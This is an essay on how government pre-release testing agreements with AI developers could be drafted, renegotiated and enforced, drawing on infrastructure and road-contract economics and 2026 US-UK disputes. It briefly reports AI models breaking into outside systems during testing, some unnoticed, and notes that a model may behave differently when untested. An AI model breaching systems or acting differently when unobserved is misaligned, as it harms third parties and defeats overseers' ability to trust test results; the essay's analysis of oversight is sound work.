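More detail does not always improve a contract, even when the parties could add it. In *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, Bajari and Tadelis (2001) studied how much detail to specify, with private construction in mind. Under a fixed-price contract, the builder keeps any money it saves, which gives it a strong reason to control costs. However, changing the design requires a new negotiation. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses the builder's costs and adds a fee, which gives the builder less reason to save but makes changes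 easier. They conclude that cost-plus contracts are better for more complex projects, because a complete design is expensive and the parties will probably have to change it anyway.

Changing a contract can be expensive even when engineers understand the work well. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) estimated that adaptation costs account for 7.5 to 14% of the winning bid on highway paving contracts. Nobody has published a similar estimate for testing agreements, which cover a technology that changes faster than road paving.

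A fixed testing contract might give testers 20 business days and a fixed list of access rights for an agreed sum. A cost-plus contract would require the developer to meet testers' reasonable requests and let it bill for staff time and compute. If the state in the worked example reimburses the developer's costs and adds a fee of 0.5, the developer earns 0.5 whether it gives deep or shallow access. It therefore no longer has a financial reason to prefer shallow access.

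Reimbursement would work only for costs the developer can bill. A developer also worries about leaks and a delayed launch, which it cannot easily bill for. If these account for half of the extra cost of deep access, the developer would still save 1.5 by giving shallow access. The developer might also waste staff time because the government was paying for it, although this matters less when access is worth five times its cost.

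Even a loose contract needs clear rules for making decisions. A cost-plus contract leaves the details of the work open but specifies who can ask for changes and who pays for them. The few lines on testing in the British memoranda contain no such rules. They have the flexibility that Bajari and Tadelis recommend for complex work, but lack the duty to cooperate that makes flexibility useful to a buyer.

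*Incentive versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2000), an earlier version of the paper, also favours making complex products in-house over buying them. Governments have partly followed this approach by employing their own testers and writing their own tests, but they can't make the model in-house.

### What better drafting could fix

Contract terms work best for facts that can be dated or counted. An agreement can specify the day access begins, the version testers receive, which filters are off and how many tokens testers can use. It can also require the developer to record every later change. A court could settle most disputes about these terms from logs and emails, if the agreement also required the developer to keep the logs.

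In the worked example, suppose such a list secured access that cost the developer 2.5 and was worth 12 to the state. The joint surplus would rise from 4 to 9.5, so better drafting would recover 5.5 of the 12 in surplus lost under shallow access. The developer would still economise on anything the list left out.

A contract can also deal with unforeseen events by changing who decides matters it does not cover. Charnock and colleagues propose a rule for resident assessors that requires the developer to give a specific reason for any refusal. A testing agreement could adopt this rule and add a deadline of, say, two working days. Testers could then ask for a kind of access that did not exist when the parties signed.

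Developers would reasonably want limits on such a clause. The agreement could exclude requests to copy the weights and cap the number of staff hours. A developer might still give a security reason for every refusal, and a judge would often be unable to tell whether the reason was genuine. An independent technical expert might be better able to tell, but the parties would have to agree in advance on who the expert would be and what the expert could see.

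A contract's wording gives much less protection against poor cooperation. A clause can require the developer to provide two engineers for ten hours a week, but it cannot make them volunteer the weakness that worries them most. It can require the developer to declare every model above a certain size, but the government would need a way to find undeclared models. No wording can establish how a model that behaved well in a test will behave when nobody is testing it.

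## When renegotiation helps and when it is leverage

Since a testing agreement cannot cover everything, the parties will sometimes want to change it after signing. Renegotiation means changing the terms in a way the contract did not provide for. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch, 2004) makes the same distinction for roads and water systems. It counts a toll increase as renegotiation only if the increase is significant and was not scheduled in the contract.

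Sometimes the parties renegotiate because they have learned something. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, a government and a developer might both have wanted to extend testing to models in internal use. At other times, one party renegotiates because it has noticed that the other now depends on the deal. A developer might wait until a government had built a laboratory for its models, then offer ten days of access instead of twenty.

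Renegotiating a contract in response to new information can leave both sides better off, but using renegotiation to exploit the other side's dependence only moves value from one side to the other. A party that expects to be exploited will also invest less from the start. A single request can combine adaptation and exploitation. For example, a developer that asks for shorter access because of a new security threat may be right about the threat and also welcome the shorter access.

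### A laboratory that nobody builds

Suppose a secure test facility for one developer's models would cost the state $6 million and create $10 million in combined benefits for the two sides, a net gain of $4 million. (These figures are invented.)

Once the facility exists, however, the state cannot recover the 6 it spent, and the building is useless without the developer's models. The developer can reopen the terms, and if the two sides bargain as equals over the 10, each gets 5. The state has then paid 6 for something worth 5 to it. If officials foresee this, they will not build, and both sides lose a worthwhile project. Instead of demanding money, the developer can take its share by shortening the tests or restricting what testers may publish.

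The state could ask the developer to pay part of the cost in advance. If the developer paid 2, the state would spend 4 and get 5, while the developer would still gain 3. The state could also design a facility that other developers could use. If the facility were worth 4 to the state without this developer, the two sides would bargain only over the remaining 6. The state would then get 4 plus 3, or 7, which is more than the full cost of 6, so it would build.

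### Who can walk away more cheaply

UK AISI has partly protected itself in this second way. Its simulated company networks work with any capable model, including Chinese ones, so they would still be useful if it fell out with one developer. Tests for weak points in one developer's safeguards are harder to reuse, as is the knowledge staff gain from months of weekly meetings with that developer's engineers.

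Developers also make investments they cannot recover. Their engineers spend time preparing special versions of a model, and the company shows testers how its safeguards work. The testers keep that knowledge even if the company later closes their accounts.

If testing were the only thing at stake, the developer would usually lose less than the government by walking away. It would lose some free expertise and goodwill but could still release its model on time. The government would lose its only access to the model before release. The US government can improve its position by using powers unrelated to testing, such as export controls. Britain has much less power of this kind over American companies.

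Either side can benefit from threatening to leave, even if it never does. Among private infrastructure projects, for instance, renegotiation was far more common than cancellation between 1990 and 2001. PPIAF's *Contract Renegotiation and Adaptation* cites a count of 48 cancellations among 2,485 projects worldwide in that period.

### Concessions in Latin America

Guasch examined more than 1,000 concessions that governments in Latin America and the Caribbean granted between 1985 and 2000. Most were meant to last 15 to 30 years.

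| Sector | Share of contracts renegotiated | Average time from award to renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Water and sanitation | 74.4% | 1.6 years |
| Transport | 54.7% | 3.1 years |
| Electricity | 9.7% | Not given |
| All sectors, including telecommunications | 30% | 2.2 years |

Unforeseeable events probably don't explain so many renegotiations so soon. Firms alone requested 61% of them and governments alone 26%. Firms also tended to benefit. Charges to users rose in 62% of cases and fell in 19%, and 69% of renegotiations delayed investments the firm had promised. Guasch suspects opportunism by both firms and governments, though some firms had legitimate reasons to renegotiate. They earned local currency but owed dollars, so the devaluations in Mexico in 1994 and Brazil in 1999 could ruin their finances through no fault of their own.

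Guasch attributes the low renegotiation rates in electricity and telecommunications partly to competition, because a government that faced unreasonable demands could often turn to another supplier. A government that wants to test a particular unreleased model can get access only from its developer, so its position is closer to that of a city with one water company.

Guasch also found that, outside telecommunications, only 8% of directly negotiated concessions were later renegotiated, compared with 46% of those awarded by competitive bidding. Guasch attributes the difference to firms getting favourable terms at the start when they negotiate directly, which gives them less reason to reopen the contract. Governments also negotiate testing agreements directly with each developer. If that explanation is right, a low rate of renegotiation may mean that the government agreed to terms that favoured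 the developer.

The mix of sectors could also explain most of the gap. About three-quarters of the directly negotiated contracts were in energy, where renegotiation was rare anyway. If each group had followed the average for its sectors, the renegotiation rates would have been roughly 20% for the directly negotiated contracts and 51% for the others.

Renegotiation also depended on how the contract defined success. Governments and firms renegotiated 70% of contracts that required particular investments but only 18% of those that set performance targets. A list of access rights resembles an investment requirement, since it specifies what the developer must supply but not how good the tests must be. A target such as "enough access for results to level off" might need fewer amendments, but it would be harder to prove in court whether the developer had met it.

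*Renegotiation of concession contracts in Latin America* (Guasch, Laffont and Straub, 2008) examines how regulators, economic shocks and the contracts themselves affected the chance of renegotiation in 307 water and transport concessions from 1989 to 2000. Their companion paper on changes initiated by governments, *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America* (2006), reports that the parties renegotiated 162 of the 307, on average 3.5 years after signing. That is later than Guasch's average of 2.2 years for the larger sample, but still very early in a contract of 20 or 30 years.

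Both papers find that it helps to have a regulator in place when the government awards the contract. An experienced, independent regulator matters most where governance is weak and politicians are likely to seize a firm's profits. CAISI signs the testing agreements itself, and no separate regulator supervises how it or the developers behave.

### When the government changes its mind

Governments can also exploit a firm's sunk investment. In Brazil, the regional government of Pernambuco cut the tolls on a private road shortly before an election. The mayor of Limeira refused the water company a price increase that was supposed to be automatic, arguing that the previous administration had signed an unfair contract.

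Guasch and colleagues modelled this political cycle. In their model, the government that signs the contract keeps to it while in office. A newly elected government can propose different terms, but the firm may refuse and continue under the old contract. The new government ignores its legal obligations and takes the firm's profits only with a small probability.

A testing agreement that either side can leave at will gives neither side this protection. If one side rejects the other's new terms, it cannot insist on the old ones, because the other can end the agreement. A side with enough leverage can therefore reopen any clause, however precisely the parties drafted it.

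Investors in infrastructure charge for the risk that a government will behave like this. According to Guasch, the risk can add two to six percentage points to the cost of capital, and a five-point rise would require user charges to increase by about 20%. A developer that receives no fee cannot raise its price, but it can protect itself by offering less at the start, for example by withholding its early checkpoints or its most sensitive documents.

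### Friendly renegotiation in Chile

Many renegotiations are cooperative. *Renegotiation in Public-Private Partnerships* (Engel, Fischer and Galetovic, 2014) reports that renegotiation added $2.8 billion to the original investment of about $8.5 billion in 50 Chilean concessions awarded between 1993 and 2006. In a sample of Chilean highways, the government led most of the renegotiations, and 83% ended by mutual agreement, while the rest went to arbitration.

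The government had a political reason to renegotiate. Congress limited what it could spend, but a concession holder could build something extra at once and collect the money later from drivers or a future government. After floods in Santiago in 2001, for instance, the government added large storm drains to three highway contracts. The drains cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the first payments were not due for several years.

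Engel and colleagues argue that firms come to expect such deals. They bid less than the road will cost, win the contract and recover the loss when the government asks for more work. Meanwhile the government gets new infrastructure before the next election. In the highway sample, 90% of the Chilean renegotiations left some of the cost to future governments.

The timing supports this account. In Chile, Colombia and Peru, more than half of renegotiations took place during construction, within about four years of the award. If unexpected events were the main cause, renegotiations should become more common over time. Careless planning would produce the same pattern, as Engel and colleagues acknowledge, so the timing is not conclusive. The motives are also hard to separate in the storm drain case, where the floods were unexpected but changing the contract also avoided a vote in Congress.

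A government can limit what a firm demands by keeping the right to buy back a concession and auction it again. Engel and colleagues think this right helps even if the government never uses it. Fischer (2014), in *Lobbying and renegotiation of PPPs in Chile*, is less optimistic about how this works in practice. When Engel suggested buying back the Route 68 highway, the minister refused, and the explanation given over lunch was that it would be too much trouble for a presidential candidate. The right does little to restrain a firm that knows the government is reluctant to use it.

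### Changes that nobody wanted

Even changing a contract in good faith is expensive. In the California paving contracts that Bajari and colleagues studied, engineers estimate how much asphalt and other material a job will need, and contractors bid a price for each unit. The estimates are almost never exactly right, and if the quantity of an item differs from the estimate by at least 25%, the two sides can renegotiate its price. They also have to negotiate when the job itself changes, for example because the ground under a road proves unstable.

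Such changes disrupt the work and cause arguments over money. Crews wait, suppliers reschedule and managers haggle. Bajari and colleagues estimated that these adaptation costs were far larger than the contractors' profit markups.

If contract changes brought pure profit, a contractor who expected an extra dollar from them would lower its bid by a dollar to win the job. In an early draft from 2007, Bajari and colleagues found that for some kinds of change, bids instead rose by about two dollars for each extra dollar contractors expected. Contractors evidently expected those changes to cost them more than the state would pay. In Latin America, by contrast, renegotiation usually benefits the firm.

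A contractor can still profit from spotting mistakes in the plans. Suppose the state expects a job to need 25,000 tons of asphalt and 10,000 square yards of pavement, but a contractor realises it will need 5,000 more tons and 3,000 fewer square yards. By raising its asphalt price from $25 to $26.60 and cutting its pavement price from $9 to $5, the contractor can keep its total bid the same and earn $20,000 more.

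Developers have a similar advantage because they know their own release plans. A company that expects to release only updates for the next year gives up very little by promising 30 days of testing for every "new" model. The government will have to reopen the agreement when it discovers that updates aren't covered. Even if both sides then act in good faith, renegotiating will take time from engineers and lawyers who may have a launch to prepare.

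### The American agreements of 2024

OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements with the US institute in August 2024, under President Biden. CAISI had renegotiated both within 21 months. NIST said the new terms reflected directives from the commerce secretary and America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. The plan directs CAISI to lead national security assessments of AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

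This resembles the political cycle that Guasch and colleagues describe, in which a new administration inherits a deal and wants something different from it. But neither their model nor the public record establishes whether the change benefits both sides. AI models became much better at hacking between 2024 and 2026, so an amendment that added more cyber tests could have benefited both. An amendment that let more agencies handle an unreleased model would have increased the developer's risk of a leak. Both versions are unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether either change was made.

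Both companies stayed, but this is only weak evidence that they were happy with the terms. Axios noted that CAISI announced the changes just after reports that the administration was considering government pre-clearance of new models. That timing would have made it awkward for either company to leave a voluntary scheme.

Anthropic's position was especially delicate because it was in open conflict with the Pentagon at the time, and that conflict may have affected CAISI itself. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job of CAISI director after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. There is no public evidence that the company accepted worse testing terms because of the conflict. But if the report is correct, officials did not keep the testing centre entirely separate from an unrelated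 dispute.

### The request not to share models with Britain

In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

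A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before American partners received the models. This is a serious reason, because a model that can find unknown software flaws can reveal them to anyone who uses it, and it makes sense to fix the software in hospitals and power grids before more people have access. The official also described the request as existing policy for every new frontier model. But UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which would fit that policy only if the Americans had finished with the model first or had agreed to share it.

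Anthropic appears to have complied. It told UK AISI that Claude Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but said the institute could still test some of the world's most capable models before release.

Although nobody amended the British memoranda, this had the same effect as a renegotiation, because access that Britain had come to rely on became conditional on another government's decision. DSIT could not have prevented this by bargaining harder with Anthropic. A developer has little reason to put an unenforceable promise to the British government ahead of a conflicting request from the US government, particularly after the US government has blocked its models once.

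The request would also have reduced the value of British testing even if UK AISI eventually received every model. Suppose a developer finishes a model 30 days before its launch. If American testers have it to themselves for the first 20 days, UK AISI gets ten. It still has "access before release", but much less time to find a flaw and check the fix.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news from Reuters, which had not yet received a response from Trump's representatives or the companies. The report gives no reason for the reversal. This helps UK AISI, but the American government could presumably repeat its request as easily as it withdrew it.

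### The Pentagon as customer and sovereign

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the clearest example of what can happen when a government wants to change terms and an AI developer refuses. However, the dispute concerned a purchase, and CAISI's testing agreement played no public part in it.

According to Anthropic's court petition, the Pentagon began using its Claude models in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. Six months later, the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the petition.

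In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. The Pentagon bought from other suppliers, as any customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can, but the designation also barred Pentagon contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic therefore stood to lose customers who had no complaint about its terms.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with opposite results. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck one down. She found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it and had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

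On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but said the law depended on Anthropic's actions, not its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, in her view, the law did not treat a contractor's open and honest enforcement of its restrictions as this kind of risk.

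The ruling does not ban Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government, and it may not be final. In October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

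The test facility example shows why this power matters in a negotiation. Without threats, the state and the developer split the 10 equally. Suppose the state can impose a loss of 6 on the developer if they fail to agree. A deal then leaves the two sides 16 better off in total than no deal. If they split that gain equally, the state ends up with 8 and the developer, whose gain of 8 is measured from a loss of 6, ends up with 2. The threat moves 3 from the developer to the state and leaves the total at 10.

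This would solve the state's original problem, since 8 is more than the 6 it spends on the facility. But it would create the same problem for the developer. If preparing the model carefully cost the developer 3, it would now lose money by doing so, and it would spend less wherever the state could not tell. The example also understates the drawbacks of threats. The Pentagon gave up a supplier whose models it was already using and has spent much of the year in court.

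The most worrying part of the ruling for testing agreements may be its use of Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Developers routinely explain their safeguards to government testers, and evaluators from several agencies can take part in CAISI's work. Unless an agreement limits how agencies use what they learn, a cautious developer might worry that a technical explanation given to one agency could help another blacklist the developer. There is no public sign that this has happened.

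### Is renegotiation harmless when nobody pays?

One could still object that testing agreements are different. Chilean drivers paid for renegotiation through higher tolls, but a testing agreement usually involves no fee, so the government cannot overpay. Either side can leave if the terms become too bad. Terms that are easy to change also let testers respond to new dangers. A rigid agreement from 2024 might have committed CAISI to studying risks that no longer seemed the most urgent.

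The point about new dangers is good, but the rest of the argument leaves out that the parties can trade the scope of testing, the number of days and the secrecy of the results, all of which have value.

The number of days of access affects whether testers find an ability. If a developer limits testers to 100,000 tokens a minute, four weeks of round-the-clock testing would allow about 40 attempts at The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, at 100 million tokens each. One week would allow about ten. If the model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, the chance that every attempt fails is 1.5% with 40 attempts and 35% with ten. Cutting the test from four weeks to one would not cost either side any money, but it would make officials over 20 times as likely to conclude wrongly that the model could not complete the attack.

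Narrowing an agreement's scope can do similar damage. Excluding internal models saves the developer some trouble but may remove the models that officials most need to see. Secrecy benefits both sides, since the developer avoids embarrassment and the ministry avoids explaining why it allowed a flawed product to launch. It harms customers, and perhaps other governments, who would have acted differently if they had known about the flaws.

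Changes to the testing terms can also burden developers. If a government demands more testing days, a company with a fixed launch date has to finish its model earlier. If the government demands that more agencies take part, the company bears a greater risk of leaks.

Mutual consent is therefore a poor test of whether a change is harmless. Both parties agreed to most of the Chilean renegotiations, which suited them because somebody else would pay later. Officials who give up ten days of testing avoid an argument now, while the consequences of a missed flaw may not appear until another government is in office. Economists could at least add up the Chilean contract and construction costs, but nobody can make a similar calculation for CAISI's agreements until the government publishes how many days and which models each version covers.

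A variation clause, which sets rules in advance for changing a contract, or an independent review panel could make opportunism harder. Even without either, a short public notice of each change would help if it stated what changed, who asked for it and when. A developer would have more trouble presenting a shorter test as a security measure if the notice showed that it made the request the week after the government finished building the laboratory.

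## Penalties for late, partial or refused access

No published testing agreement penalizes a developer for late, partial or refused access. The British memoranda are not legally binding, so they give developers no legal duty to provide access. The White House accord carries no penalties and, according to PYMNTS, doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. CAISI's unpublished agreements might contain penalties. Under the June order, developers are to work with the government through "protected agreements", according to the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026), and these might also contain penalties.

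A penalty would need a binding duty to give access, and that duty would have to continue after the agreement ended, at least for any model already in training when the developer gave notice of withdrawal. Otherwise the developer could leave just before access was due, as NIST's consortium template would allow.

### What a court would enforce

The usual tool is a liquidated damages clause, in which the parties fix in advance the sum owed for a stated breach. For instance, a builder might owe $2,000 for each day a school opens late. The school does not have to prove what the delay cost, and the builder knows how much it is risking. Such a clause would suit a testing agreement, since the harm from a missed test is very hard to prove.

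American courts generally enforce damages that a contract fixes in advance if the amount was a reasonable forecast of the loss, and they allow more room for error when the loss is hard to prove. They treat a much larger sum as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. In *Priebe & Sons v. United States* (1947), the government had charged a supplier of dried eggs for missing an inspection deadline. The Supreme Court rejected the charge because a late inspection could not harm the government as long as the eggs were ready to ship on time. A developer that gave access three days late but still left testers enough time could make a similar argument.

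English courts are more willing to enforce such terms. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), which decided two disputes. In one, the seller of a stake in an advertising group lost later instalments of the price for breaking a promise not to compete. In the other, a driver objected to an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park. The court upheld the terms in both. The judges called the law on penalties "an ancient, haphazardly constructed edifice", but they kept it and changed the test. A sum is now a penalty if it is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the innocent party", as quoted by the law firm CMS. The old test, whether the sum was a genuine estimate of the loss, is no longer decisive, according to the UKSC Blog's *The Supreme Court on the penalties doctrine* (2015).

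The car park is the closer parallel to a missed test. The company that ran it lost no money when one driver stayed too long, but it had an interest in keeping spaces free for the shops' customers. Addleshaw Goddard's *A reinterpretation of consumer protection law* notes that the interest can even belong to a third party. A government could likewise argue that it has an interest in timely tests because they protect hospitals and banks, even if the ministry that signed the agreement loses very little when a test is late.

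Setting the figure too high is risky because English judges refuse to enforce a penalty at all, rather than reducing it to a reasonable amount, and the state then has to prove its actual loss. They judge the clause as of the date the parties agreed to it, so a later disaster would not justify a sum that was excessive at the start.

A government could try to draft around the penalty rule, which covers only remedies for breach. If a contract requires a test and charges the developer for refusing, the charge may be a penalty. If the contract instead lets the developer choose between testing and paying, the UK Supreme Court would treat the payment as part of the bargain, and the rule would not apply. The choice would have to be real, because judges look at the substance of a term and not its label. The government would then have agreed to let a rich company pay to keep a dangerous model away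 from testers.

### What the state loses when a test is missed

The direct loss is small. If 15 testers who cost $1,000 a day each had nothing to do for 20 working days, the state would lose $300,000.

The larger loss is the chance to fix a flaw before anyone exploits it, and estimating that takes several guesses. Suppose testers have a 30% chance of finding a serious flaw, the developer would fix it before launch in 80% of such cases, and attackers would otherwise have a 5% chance of using it to cause $1 billion of damage. The expected loss from missing the test is then 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.05 × $1 billion, or $12 million. If the damage would be $10 billion, it is $120 million.

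Past incidents do little to narrow this range, because nobody can estimate damage that the victims have not found. PYMNTS reported that when OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside systems during testing in the summer of 2026, some of the targeted organisations never noticed.

Most of the loss would also fall on the public, not on the agency that signed. US federal highway rules are a useful precedent because they let states count inconvenience to the public when setting the daily charge for delay. A figure of around $12 million might therefore pass the American test, provided officials wrote down their assumptions before signing. A British government could probably set a higher figure.

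### How large a penalty would have to be

Whether $12 million would change a developer's behaviour depends on what the developer gains by avoiding the test. Suppose that testers are due to have the final version of a model for 14 days before launch. The developer lets them test an older version instead and releases the new one immediately. If each day of earlier release is worth $5 million, it gains $70 million. (These figures are invented, like those above.)

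If the government detects half of such breaches, the developer expects to pay only half the time, so the penalty must be at least twice the gain:

smallest penalty = gain ÷ chance of detection = $70 million ÷ 0.5 = $140 million.

A government can deter an open refusal with a smaller penalty than a hidden breach requires, because officials can hardly miss a refusal. A $70 million penalty would be enough for an open refusal, while a breach that officials detect only one time in ten would need $700 million. Audit access reduces the penalty needed by making detection more likely.

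The $140 million would be hard to defend in an American court. Doubling a sum because half of breaches go undetected is a sensible way to deter them, but it doesn't help forecast the loss from a single breach. An English judge could at least consider the state's interest in making developers comply, although $140 million is more than eleven times the estimated loss.

An economist might object to the larger penalty too. If a missed test costs society $12 million and early release is worth $70 million, preventing the release does more harm than good. A penalty of $24 million, the harm divided by the chance of detection, would make the developer account for the harm but still let it release early. But the $70 million is the developer's private gain, and much of it may come from customers who would otherwise have bought from a rival or waited two weeks. The $12 million estimate could also be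 wrong by a factor of ten. Officials who fear a catastrophe have good reason to want the larger penalty, but they would be mistaken to call it compensation.

### Why a developer would want something in return

No developer would currently sign such a clause, because developers already give access for free and can usually stop when they like. Even a company that intended to comply might worry about a good-faith dispute, for example over whether a late correction had created a new version. If it saw a 5% chance of losing such a dispute, the clause would cost it an expected $7 million per model. The companies most willing to sign would also be those least likely to breach.

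The state could instead offer a reward for allowing the test. A $70 million bonus would cancel out the gain from skipping it, but would use the equivalent of seven years of CAISI's funding on a single model. Getting every major developer to sign at once would be cheaper, since a company loses less by waiting when its rivals have to wait too. Competing firms would need legal advice before agreeing on anything that affected their release dates.

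Legal certainty might be the best thing the state can offer a developer. In building contracts, liquidated damages for delay usually replace any other claim over the same delay. A developer that remembers the Fable shutdown might accept a known maximum penalty if officials promised not to respond to the same breach with export controls or a blacklist. The Commerce Department could perhaps make this promise for itself, but not easily for the Pentagon, so the promise would protect the developer less than it appeared to. A legislature could avoid the negotiation by setting fines in a statute.

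### Paying for speed and charging for delay on roads

Road contracts provide much better evidence on how firms respond to such incentives. California awarded some highway contracts through auctions that counted both price and time. Suppose the state values each day at $10,000. A firm that bids $2 million and 100 days scores $3 million, while a firm that bids $2.2 million and 60 days scores $2.8 million and wins. The state pays $200,000 more, and drivers get 40 fewer days of roadworks.

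Lewis and Bajari (2011), in *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives*, compared such contracts with otherwise similar ones from 2003 to 2008. Contractors finished 30 to 40% faster under the time-and-price design, and the benefit to commuters exceeded the extra cost to the state. Using a model of how firms bid, Lewis and Bajari also estimated that moving every contract to an efficient version of the design would have been worth $1.14 billion, or nearly 22% of the contracts' total value. The comparison is firmer evidence than the model's estimate, though the state did not choose at random which projects to award this way.

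Minnesota's standard contracts were simpler. The state allowed a certain number of working days and charged a fixed sum for each day beyond them. *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk* (Lewis and Bajari, 2011) studied 466 of these contracts from 1996 to 2005, using daily records kept by the state's engineers. Contractors evidently paid attention to the deadline. They finished 55% of projects early, 34% late and 11% exactly on time, and they worked faster when a job turned out bigger than expected. The results imply that doubling the daily charge would reduce the chance of lateness by around 20%. Lewis and Bajari could not rule out other explanations for this pattern, such as firms worrying about their reputations.

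The state collected damages in only 24% of late cases, because an engineer could waive them once the road was safe to use. Contractors usually knew about a waiver in advance and could then take their time, so projects with waivers were more likely to be late. Allowing for this, Lewis and Bajari estimated that the state enforced damages on about 45% of contracts.

Testers would face similar pressure to be lenient because they need the same developer's help with its next model. If a government detected half of all breaches and enforced the penalty in 45% of those, the developer in the example would pay for 22.5% of its breaches, and the smallest effective penalty would rise from $140 million to $311 million. It would be better for an official outside the testing team to decide on waivers.

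Minnesota's design also achieved much less than it could have. On an average contract of $1.2 million, the benefit to commuters, minus contractors' extra costs, was about $26,000 compared with having no time incentive. Enforcing every charge would have more than doubled this. The best alternative that Lewis and Bajari simulated was a "lane rental", which charges the contractor for every day from the start of the work. It gained $267,000, even when the daily charge was only 10% of what the disruption cost commuters. A lane rental gives contractors a reason to finish early, which a deadline does not. It added little risk, since the standard deviation of contractors' payments was only about $12,000.

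A testing agreement with a single deadline would have the same weakness, because a developer would gain nothing by opening access early. Road builders can raise their bids to cover a lane rental charge, but a developer that receives no fee cannot, so the state could give credit in time instead. For example, a developer that provided an early version ten days sooner might owe five fewer days of access to the final one. This would cost the state no money, but it would have to keep enough days at the end to check what customers will actually get.

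### Token access and tests that nobody runs

A penalty for lateness encourages developers to provide access on time, but not to help the testers once they have it. Lewis and Bajari recognise that a builder could likewise skimp on quality to save time. They consider this less of a problem on roads because an engineer monitors the work, and they found no difference in quality violations between California's two kinds of contract.

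Most testing agreements have no equivalent of that engineer. A developer could avoid a daily charge by opening an account on the due date with every filter on and a rate limit too low for long tests. To prevent this, the agreement could borrow Minnesota's idea of a working day and count a day only if testers could use the agreed version at the agreed speed with the agreed filters off. This would not help if the developer's staff answered questions slowly and vaguely. A large penalty might encourage this, since a cautious lawyer would advise staff to supply only what the agreement lists.

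Penalties for hiding bad results can discourage developers from looking for them. If a developer must report every dangerous ability it finds, and faces heavy penalties for failing to, it can protect itself by not checking whether, for example, its model can attack a water system. It would be safer to penalise developers for skipping listed tests and exempt them from penalties for problems they find and report promptly. Testers would need the right to update the list, or developers would soon be running tests that every new model passes.

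### What a slow tester should owe

The state should compensate the developer when it causes the delay. It could hardly pay the full loss, since two days at $5 million a day would use up CAISI's annual budget. Compensating the developer with time is again more practical. If testers are not ready on the agreed date, the testing period could start without them, and if they have not finished by the last day, the developer could release the model. Minnesota gave its contractors similar relief by letting its engineers exclude days lost to bad weather or to mistakes in the state's own design.

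This rule would be hard on a small institute. If two developers launched models in the same week, CAISI might have to give up one of the tests, and a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could schedule its launch close to another developer's. A short extension when launches coincide would reduce the problem.

Extra time would not compensate the developer for a leak, however, which could cost it far more than any penalty in these examples. A fair agreement would need a separate promise to pay the developer for losses from a leak.

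### Sanctions outside the contract

A government can also punish poor access without a penalty clause by withdrawing something else the developer wants, most obviously public contracts. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) warned that the voluntary review might be an unofficial requirement for companies with federal contracts. Britain has disclaimed this kind of pressure in DSIT's memorandums with OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

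Losing a contract may hurt a developer less than its headline value suggests. A $200 million contract with a 20% profit margin is worth $40 million to the company, which is less than the $70 million it gained by skipping the test. The government also loses a product it wanted. It might be better to require every company to submit an AI model for testing before selling it to the government. Bidders would know the rule in advance, and officials could easily justify it because they would be using the model themselves. The rule would not cover models that a developer never offers to the government.

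Withdrawing a federal site or a power connection could cost a developer much more, but closing a working data centre would also hurt its workers and customers. Officials could more credibly threaten to refuse permission to expand.

A government could also stop telling the developer what its testers learn. This would cost no money, but withholding the details of a serious flaw would leave the public using the flawed model. The government could safely withhold only less urgent help, such as joint research or comparisons with rival models.

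All these sanctions are open to political misuse. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role in choosing which organisations get early access could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners for early access, as the Mondaq briefing noted, so a company that lost its preferred partners would struggle to show that the decision was unfair.

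There is no public case of a government punishing a developer for refusing a test. But the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that officials will use procurement powers in a dispute over a company's terms. Officials could use a complaint about poor access as a pretext for a similar dispute, especially if the testing agreement was secret.

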